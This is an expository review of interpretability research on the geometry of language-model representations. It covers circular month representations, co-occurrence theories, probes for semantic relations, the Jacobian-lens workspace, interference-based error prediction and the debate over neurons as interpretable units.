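To demonstrate value coding, the researchers trained a small network to classify the direction from one US city to another as one of eight compass directions. They sampled the pairs so that no two cities were correlated, yet a linear probe could predict the coordinates of held-out cities from their learned vectors with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions in the vectors that encode coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The result was similar for a network trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the relevant directions encode sines and cosines, which trace circles. Accuracy was 94% with only those directions and 3% without them.

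The two explanations are hard to separate in a language model. Both predict that months will form a circle, because months are correlated in the training text and storing each month's position in the year helps a network answer questions about dates. The interventions on the weekday circle don't distinguish the explanations either, because a network can use a circle that arose from correlations in the text.

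### From symmetry in text to circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes mathematically. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from co-occurrence. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other, here within 16 words. The co-occurrence score is

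Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

A pair of words scores 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −1 if a third as often. Given enough dimensions, these models learn vectors whose dot products approximately equal the scores.

The crucial assumption is symmetry, meaning that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In a simple example with the four seasons, each season scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons before and after it, and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, so spring, summer, autumn and winter lie in order on a circle.

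With more values, the same reasoning gives a sum of waves. Each principal component rises and falls regularly through the year, and if the scores fall off exponentially with distance, the slowest waves are the largest. The two waves that repeat once a year form the circle, and faster ones bend it out of its plane. For example, if the exponential falls by a factor of 2.7 over six months, the slowest waves have about 3.5 times the variance of the next ones. Years of history form an open, rippled curve because they don't wrap around, and places form a surface. According to the theory, linear probes can recover dates and coordinates because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave reduces the error.

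Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B. The curves for months and years agreed well with the theory, while those for US states followed it more loosely. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of unusually many articles. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb. In Gemma, "May" stayed out of place in every layer when it was the whole prompt, but moved towards its place on the circle when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

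In their most informative experiment, they set the score for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because "ski" occurs with December more than with August and "beach" does the reverse. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. December and January can therefore be neighbours without ever occurring together, as long as they occur with the same other words. The time of year influences so many words that setting the scores for a few pairs to 0 makes little difference.

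This account differs from the bag-of-words one in what happens to the circle as dimensions are added. Karkada and colleagues' circle remains even with as many dimensions as words, because the training reproduces co-occurrence itself, while Prieto and colleagues' disappears once there are enough dimensions. Predicting the next word seems closer to the first case, since words that fit the same contexts need similar probabilities in those contexts. Researchers could test which account fits better by checking whether the months still form a circle in wider language models trained on the same text.

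### Distances along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distances along such a curve mean. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity of nearby values is a smooth, decreasing function of their squared distance. They prove from these assumptions that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between values, so thirty days in spring take up the same length as thirty days in autumn, however the curve bends.

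To test this, they estimated distances along the curves by moving from neighbour to neighbour. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text embedding model, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. The fit was weaker for colours on a colour wheel. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small were almost perfectly in order, but recent years were too far apart. The correlation reached 0.99 once they measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

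Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one failed, so the 0.99 describes the curve but doesn't confirm a prediction. The uneven spacing also suggests that the symmetry Karkada and colleagues assume holds only approximately for years in GPT-2.

Modell and colleagues assume that similarity falls with distance, and Karkada and colleagues explain why it would. But the two theories aren't fully compatible. If similarity falls off exponentially, the full curve is so jagged that halving the step between two nearby values divides the distance between their points by only 1.4. The measured length then grows without limit as the steps get smaller, so the theorem about lengths can't apply. Keeping only the slowest waves makes the curve smooth again, which may be why Modell and colleagues had to reduce their text embeddings to a few principal components to see simple distances.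 They doubt that the remaining components are only noise, because these often show clear structure too.

### Statistics or meaning?

If a circle of months comes from co-occurrence, one can argue that it is a fact about texts rather than meanings. Barenholtz gives some good examples to support this view. The further east a place lies, the closer the static vector for its name tends to be to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". A probe can use this to predict longitude, but a place's location doesn't depend on spelling. Averaged static vectors also identified which of twelve emotions a character felt in 41–51% of stories, compared with 8% for guessing. The stories never named the emotion, so their other words evidently carried information about it.

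The opposite view, known as the distributional view, is that patterns of use are much of what meaning is. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words such as "oculist" and "lawyer" differ in meaning roughly as much as their contexts do, in a passage quoted in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". On this view, a geometry that follows patterns of use is semantic, not a statistical substitute for something semantic.

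The experiment with the deleted months supports a modest version of the distributional view. The circle reflects both which months occur together and the seasons, which affect what people do and therefore what they write about. The British spellings show the limits of the argument, because some patterns in text depend on who wrote it rather than what it is about.

### Hot and cold

Antonyms are a good test for both views. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" differ in one word, so models that learn from context place "hot" and "cold" close together. This looks like a failure if distance is meant to measure difference in meaning. A defender of the distributional view can reply that "hot" and "cold" mean nearly the same thing, since both describe temperature and they differ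 in a single respect. That difference should also affect which words appear with them, because "hot" goes with "oven" and "cold" with "ice". If the defender is right, distance will not separate antonyms from synonyms, but some other feature of the geometry should.

Cao and colleagues looked for such a feature in pairs of nouns from separate sentences. Their probe learns a matrix for each relation and multiplies it by the two words' activations to get a score. It then predicts the relation with the highest score. None of the test words appeared in training. The table gives the probe's F1 score minus that of a probe trained on random vectors. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true pairs it finds.

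| Relation | Static vectors | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| More general word | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Whole that contains the part | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Llama did about twice as well as static vectors on the first two relations, but no better on synonyms and antonyms. Cao and colleagues think the poor synonym results may be evidence against the distributional view, which predicts that synonyms have almost identical patterns of use. But the poor results may come partly from the probe. Llama's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so each of the probe's matrices has nearly 17 million entries, yet it was trained on only about 2,500 synonym pairs and 125 antonym pairs. A probe that memorises its training pairs will do badly on new words even if the relation is there. Another possible reason is that the main results come from the last layer, which mostly serves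 to predict the next word.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, got very different results by putting both words into one prompt, such as "A and B are connected". They averaged the activations over the prompt and trained a linear probe to classify each pair as having one of four relations or none. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe classified 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs correctly. Cosine similarity between the two words, measured without the prompts, hardly distinguished antonyms from synonyms.

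The two studies are compatible if Llama computes the relation when it processes both words, instead of storing it in each word's position. Another explanation is that the probe could partly be detecting prefixes, since WordNet's antonyms include pairs such as "able" and "unable". Diera and Scherp didn't run the same test on static vectors, which would have shown how much of the 98% requires a language model.

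The evidence on antonyms is compatible with the distributional view, but it limits what we can infer from closeness. Two words lie close together when people use them in similar contexts. That is often enough to group words into categories, such as words for temperature, but the distance between two words doesn't measure how much their meanings differ.

### What co-occurrence can't explain

On some tests, language models capture more than static word vectors do. Much of Llama-2-7B's advantage in predicting coordinates comes from placing names in the right country, which richer word associations could also do. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at 0.35, compared with 0.06 for static vectors of the words in the name. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries narrowed the gap, reaching 0.25 against Llama's 0.36 on the places they covered. In another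 study, all 25 language models tested distinguished sentences about pain from sentences about intense pleasant experiences. Static vectors separated the two only weakly when Barenholtz repeated that test, scoring 0.66–0.71 where guessing scores 0.5.

But static vectors capture co-occurrence only crudely. They combine all uses of a word and ignore word order, so a model can outperform them just by tracking which words occur in which contexts. Co-occurrence may also explain shapes that a model learns from the prompt rather than the training text. When a prompt lists words in the order of a random walk on a grid, language models arrange their activations like the grid. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the models do this by computing co-occurrence within the prompt.

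A stricter test would keep the words the same and change only the meaning of the sentence. "The soup was cold after it was hot" and "The soup was hot after it was cold" contain the same words, so any baseline that averages word vectors gives them the same position. In both sentences, the last temperature word describes the soup's earlier state, not its final one. Researchers could find the direction from cold to hot using simple sentences about other things, then check whether the activations at the end of each soup sentence lie on the side that matches the final state. Success across many antonym pairs and sentence patterns that were not used to find the directions would show that the geometry reflects the state described in a way that word co-occurrence can't explain.

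## Whether the model uses the geometry

A network's activations can have semantic geometry that the network doesn't use. In WikiText, for example, the raw data columns for the months form a circle before anyone trains a model on them. If a network only passed its input along, the same circle would appear in its activations and a decomposition could find it there, but the circle would reflect the texts rather than how the network computes.

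### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research developed this possibility into a general argument. They distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of how activations are distributed, from features of the model, which give the simplest account of how later layers use those activations. Methods that examine one layer in isolation, such as sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, look for features of the activations. Each of the argument's four premises describes a way the two kinds of feature can differ.

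1. **Activations contain structure that the network ignores.** Suppose a network computes a function of two inputs, x and y, which always fall on a complicated curve in the data. Even if the network treats x and y as unrelated, its activations will lie on a version of that curve.
2. **The network may divide a shape differently.** A sparse autoencoder might cover a curve with 500 features while the network treats it as 100 segments, some much finer than others. The weekday circle may be a case of this, since Gupta and colleagues found that later layers responded to it more like seven separate states than a continuous loop.
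3. **The sparsest description may not be the one the network uses.** Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder can use one feature per object ("red square") or two ("red" and "square"), and sparsity favours one.
4. **Computing something leaves by-products.** A layer may need many neurons to compute a quantity, although later layers read only one combination of them.

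The third premise also affects the angles. The features for "red square" and "red circle", like those for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz, would be neighbours only because they share a component. The dictionary of objects would therefore seem to have a semantic geometry that the dictionary of colours and shapes lacks. Apollo's researchers grant that sparsity sometimes favours separate colour and shape features. Three colours and three shapes active at once would require six separate features, compared with nine for the pairs. But the number of active features depends on the data and doesn't show which description the later layers use.

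For the fourth premise, Apollo's example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Three neurons are enough to show the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

output = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the hidden activations are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and the outputs are 0, 1, 4 and 9. The output depends only on the projection onto (1, 2, 2)/3. The first principal component of the four activations is about (0.78, 0.57, 0.26). It accounts for 95% of their variance but is 36° away from the direction that determines the output. The activations alone don't identify that direction, because it comes from the output weights.

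In this example one can simply look at the weights, but Apollo's researchers also imagine a large network in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so the functions' subspaces have to overlap. A decomposition might then produce directions that look interpretable, because each responds to inputs for a particular function, but that have no simple role in the next layer.

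### Can't one just intervene?

Several readers replied that steering or removing a feature would show whether the model uses it. This can test the first premise, since changing something the network ignores should have no effect, but it helps less with the others. In the x² example, moving one unit along the principal component changes the output by 2.4, compared with 3 for the correct direction. An experimenter who didn't know the answer would probably conclude that the network uses the principal component. Apollo's researchers also point out that one can't easily use an intervention to distinguish the right direction from another with high cosine similarity to it.

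Interventions can also mislead. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against explicit alternatives. For a claim about geometry, an alternative might be that the network looks up the nearest weekday and ignores the distances between weekdays.

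Another reader argued that a dictionary can contain either "red" or "red square" and "red circle", as long as people can understand the features, because the effects of the two object features together account for the effect of "red". Apollo's researchers answered that the same argument would justify using the raw coordinates, which lose no information. The reader is right that a dictionary can be useful without matching the network's own units. But the argument doesn't apply to the angles between features, because the choice between "red" and "red square" determines whether there is any semantic geometry to find.

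Apollo's researchers don't regard their argument as decisive, and they suggest using information from other layers or from the weights. One reader noted that gradients would solve the toy example. A gradient measures how much the output changes when each neuron's value changes slightly, and here it is (1, 2, 2) for every input. Using more layers isn't enough by itself, because if the next layer only rotates a curve that the network doesn't use, a method that examines both layers will find the curve twice.

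### Comparing features by what they change

Describing a feature by its effects is one way to include the rest of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the model's scores for every vocabulary entry changed. They compared each result with the output for the autoencoder's full reconstruction, not the original activation, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count as effects of the feature.

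Removing a feature always moves the activation along the same decoder direction, but the effect on the output can vary because later layers combine the change with the rest of the text. Hoang and colleagues collected the effects in up to 64 contexts per feature, scaled each to length one and examined their arrangement. The average cosine is 1 if all the effects point the same way. Effects split evenly between two opposite directions also lie on a line, but they largely cancel out. The effects might also form several groups, fill a low-dimensional subspace or have no clear shape.

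The study distinguishes value-like features, which carry information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. It used RAVEL's city questions to select value-like features. Pointer-like features had to be active in at least 90% of a task's examples and meet a similar requirement across different prompts. The tasks were copying, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules and translating words, although translation also needs remembered vocabulary.

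The pointer-like features mattered for the tasks. In one autoencoder, removing nine of them lowered accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. But hardly any had a consistent effect on the output. The table counts features by the shape of their effects, excluding value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

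| Features | Number tested | One direction | A few dimensions | Opposite or grouped directions | No clear shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three autoencoders | 239 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 233 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 6,620 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 718 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 1,211 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features tested had effects in one direction. A decoder direction may therefore be a poor guide to what a feature does. Neighbouring features in the dictionary could have different effects, or one feature could have unrelated effects in two prompts.

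The difference between value-like and pointer-like features is harder to interpret. A feature that is active whenever the model copies a word has to help produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so selecting such features almost guarantees varied effects. A value-like feature may be active only for cities in one country, so the answer is always the same. The value-like sets are also very broad. The ReLU set originally had 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and they can't all be specifically about countries. The minimum of eight contexts may have excluded some of the most specific features, which might also have had the most consistent effects.

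These shapes describe the effects of one feature at a time. To test whether features with similar meanings also have similar effects, one could check whether the features for France and Spain change the output in more similar ways than the features for France and jazz.

### Directions chosen by their average effect

Researchers can also identify directions by their effects, using the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) found that the leading directions of a Jacobian computed for a particular input often correspond to concepts related to the most likely next token.

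Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) instead averages the Jacobian over 1,000 texts. The averages cover effects at the same position and at all later ones:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation in a middle layer and h_final is an activation after the last layer. If u is the unembedding vector for a token, Jᵀu is the direction in the middle layer that most increases the token's score per unit of length, averaged over texts and positions. The paper calls this method the Jacobian lens. It gives each vocabulary token one direction, which represents the model's readiness to produce that token next or later.

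Averaging removes effects that depend on context. If a direction raises the score for "apple" by 2 in half of the texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens therefore tends to miss the pointer-like features that Hoang and colleagues studied, even when those features are important.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens directions can span the whole space and don't form an ordinary subspace. The paper defines the J-space as the set of all sums of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. At any given point in a text, the J-space part accounts for less than 10% of the variance of the activations.

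To test how much this small part matters, the researchers estimated a vector for each concept from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations after "Tell me about [concept]". They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts and split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the one it had chosen for another. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space parts, and in 5% when they swapped the remainders. The latter rate fell to zero when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

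The contrast arises partly because the lens picks directions that make the model more likely to produce a word. The swaps also scaled both parts to the same length. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, and the scaling gave it a considerable advantage. The swaps therefore show that the J-space part has much more effect per unit of length, not that it contributes twelve times as much in normal operation.

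Other tests were less circular. Removing the ten strongest lens directions across a wide range of layers cut accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The model evidently uses these directions for more than choosing the next word, though it can do a lot without them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* finds it unsurprising that intermediate results are stored as directions, since they have to pass through the residual stream, but cautions that this working memory may not have all the properties the original paper attributes to the J-space.

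### Meaning among the workspace directions

The lens directions follow semantic categories. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list, the strongest lens tokens included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, most of the strongest tokens were animals, including some that hadn't appeared yet. In lists of 80 related words, nearly all the words ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one layer after the model had read only the first few. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked that high. When the list switched from animals to colours, colour words replaced the animals almost immediately.

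The paper interprets the result as a representation of the category, and the model probably isn't representing 80 animals separately. The neighbourhoods could also come from the vocabulary. Each lens direction is Jᵀ times a token's unembedding vector, so tokens with similar unembedding vectors will have similar lens directions. Park and colleagues found that sibling categories have similar vectors in Gemma's vocabulary, and co-occurrence may explain this similarity. Comparing the lens directions with the unembedding vectors would show how much the middle layers add to the semantic arrangement.

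The arrangement is fairly stable across layers. The paper compared the similarities among lens directions in each pair of layers and found that the pattern stayed much the same from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the lens gave mostly noise, and in later layers it mainly predicted the next token.

But later layers don't always preserve a point's position between two concepts. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with mixtures of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From around the start of the middle block, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. As with the weekdays, the countries behaved more like separate categories than points on a continuous scale.

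The paper also tested whether the weights are suited to these particular directions. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. The researchers also searched for the attention heads that best relayed the lens directions to other positions without mixing them up. As a control, they repeated the search after rotating all the lens directions together, which preserves the angles between them. Even the best heads for the rotated directions performed much worse.

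This control shows that the heads depend on where the directions lie in the space, but two sets of directions with exactly the same angles between them can have very different effects. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions, but the angles between them can't explain the result.

### Predicting errors from angles

If angles do affect computation, they should help predict how a model behaves on questions it has not yet been asked. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong from only its activations for the separate concepts.

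They start from superposition. Garg and colleagues showed that suitable readouts can recover features even when their directions have high cosines. Lu and colleagues argue that real networks are noisy, which makes overlapping features harder to separate. For n directions a₁ to aₙ that are relevant to a question, they define compositional interference as

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|.

CI is calculated from the direction that overlaps most with the others. If three directions have pairwise cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the largest total for one direction is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so CI is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. For two directions, CI is half the absolute value of their cosine.

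One test used two-part questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues measured the angle between an activation from "author of 1984" and one from "birth year of George Orwell", and used it to predict whether the model would answer the combined question correctly. They included only questions where the model got both parts right, so any errors came from combining them.

The raw angles were misleading because the activations clustered by prompt type and topic, and whatever the activations in a cluster share raises the cosines between them. Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average activation before measuring angles, which improved the predictions.

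With this correction, Llama-3.2-3B made more errors on questions with high interference. When Lu and colleagues sorted the questions into bins by CI, the correlation between a bin's CI and its accuracy was −0.855. Predictions for individual questions were also better than the baseline, which for their measure equals the model's overall error rate. The results were similar in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. A correlation across bins is usually much stronger than one across individual questions, because averaging removes most of the variation within each bin. The −0.855 therefore doesn't mean the method can reliably identify which questions the model will get wrong.

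Lu and colleagues had first tried the method on small transformers trained to follow commands such as "jump left twice". They varied the networks' size from 8 to 64 dimensions and the share of possible commands in the training data from 4% to 80%. CI ranked the commands by difficulty better than chance in every network whose accuracy wasn't extremely high or low. The researchers also checked that command length and co-occurrence in the training data didn't explain the result.

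In another experiment, models answered factual questions in different languages. The experiment represented each fact by the activation for the English question, and each language by a subspace fitted to 1,200 passages. For every language, CI predicted Llama-3.2-3B's errors better than the model's error rate in that language did. The same was true of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, except for Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may store facts directly in Chinese because its training was bilingual, so it doesn't have to combine an English-based fact with a separate language.

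In the language experiment, the basis vectors of the subspace are at right angles to one another, so CI is proportional to the sum of the fact's absolute cosines with them. This sum depends on more than the angle between the fact and the subspace. Suppose the projection of a fact onto the subspace has length 0.5, which makes the angle 60°. The sum is 0.5 if the projection lies along one basis vector, but 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 if it is spread evenly over 25. Comparing CI with the length of the projection would show whether the angle itself predicts errors.

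The method also needs some answers to combined questions, because Lu and colleagues used 10% of the data to choose the layer. It can then rank new combinations without running them. This is still a more demanding test of geometry than in most of the studies described so far, which explain behaviour researchers had already observed.

However, the angles that predict errors aren't a straightforward measure of similarity in meaning. Subtracting each cluster's average removes much of what questions on the same topic share, and what remains may be specific to a particular fact. High interference also counts as harmful here, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that overlap helps to reconstruct words that often occur together. The two findings are compatible if overlap helps with familiar combinations and hurts with unfamiliar ones. The correlations also don't establish that overlap causes the errors,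 because less familiar facts might both have less distinct activations and be harder to combine. Changing the angle between two concepts while keeping everything else the same would test this more directly.

### The case for neurons

Another response to Apollo's argument is to use the network's own neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward block computes one number from the incoming activation, and the block multiplies a fixed vector for that neuron by the number and adds the result to the residual stream. In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream are an arbitrary choice of axes, but the neurons aren't, because the nonlinear function applies to each one separately. Neurons are therefore features of the model by construction, whether or not people can interpret them.

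Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because most neurons seemed uninterpretable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to automatically explain the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of them (1.7%) had short explanations that accounted for more than half of the neuron's variance. Many neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated things, and superposition seemed to explain why.

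Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, that researchers misinterpreted some of the early evidence for superposition, which he had helped to produce. In one InceptionV1 circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons. Researchers assumed that later neurons would recombine the signal, but he now reports that nothing reads that combination. On this account, the supposed hidden feature was present in the activations but the model didn't use it, much as Apollo's researchers had warned.

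Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained one. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

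Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations are counted separately. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, where a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

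He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The idea of recursive generalisation makes this problem worse, because people can often find a chain that connects two unrelated concepts. Watching a neuron acquire the links one by one is good evidence, but judging a finished network would require knowing how often people find equally convincing chains between randomly paired concepts.

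Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward units for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those units to zero increased the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons have unrelated functions.

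### Three objections to neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested the three main reasons for abandoning neurons. It used the Jacobian lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream, instead of looking only at what activates the neuron.

The first objection is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron can add one vector when its activation is positive and the opposite vector when it is negative.

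Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The finding is evidence against another objection, that neurons in different layers are hard to compare because representations change from layer to layer. If the result holds generally, angles between output vectors from different layers can also be meaningful.

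The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons, but a fact can be distributed and still be interpretable. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and found that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

How we classify the "John" neuron also depends on whether we compare neurons by their inputs or their outputs. The two questions that activate it have little in common, so we would call it a mixture based on its inputs, but would group it with other neurons for names based on its outputs.

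If these findings hold up, researchers don't need to train a second model to interpret the first, and the angles in a dictionary may reflect its training more than the network. Cammarata argues for studying networks directly, but trained tools still have some advantages. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse for detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

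### Are networks really that clean?

The small share of neurons that Qwen needs may not be typical. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss in 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold, so explaining a single prediction involves more neurons in the larger models. Even the largest Gemma needed a much higher share than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in Qwen.

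*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the principal components of activations in AlexNet, an older vision network, described the network more completely than its neurons did and were easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's old architecture produces messy neurons. If so, the case for neurons depends on the network.

A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in unexpected situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate problematic behaviour in such situations.

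The workspace experiments provide the strongest evidence against treating single neurons as the main units. Some feed-forward blocks strongly amplified the lens directions, but they amplified the output directions of individual neurons from the previous layer only about as much as random directions. Later layers seem to respond more to combined directions than to one neuron's contribution. A list of neurons also leaves out what attention heads add to the residual stream.

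Neurons and subspaces may help explain different parts of the same computation. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama that do the addition, but showing that weekdays, months and sums share a representation of the result required patching the answer subspace.
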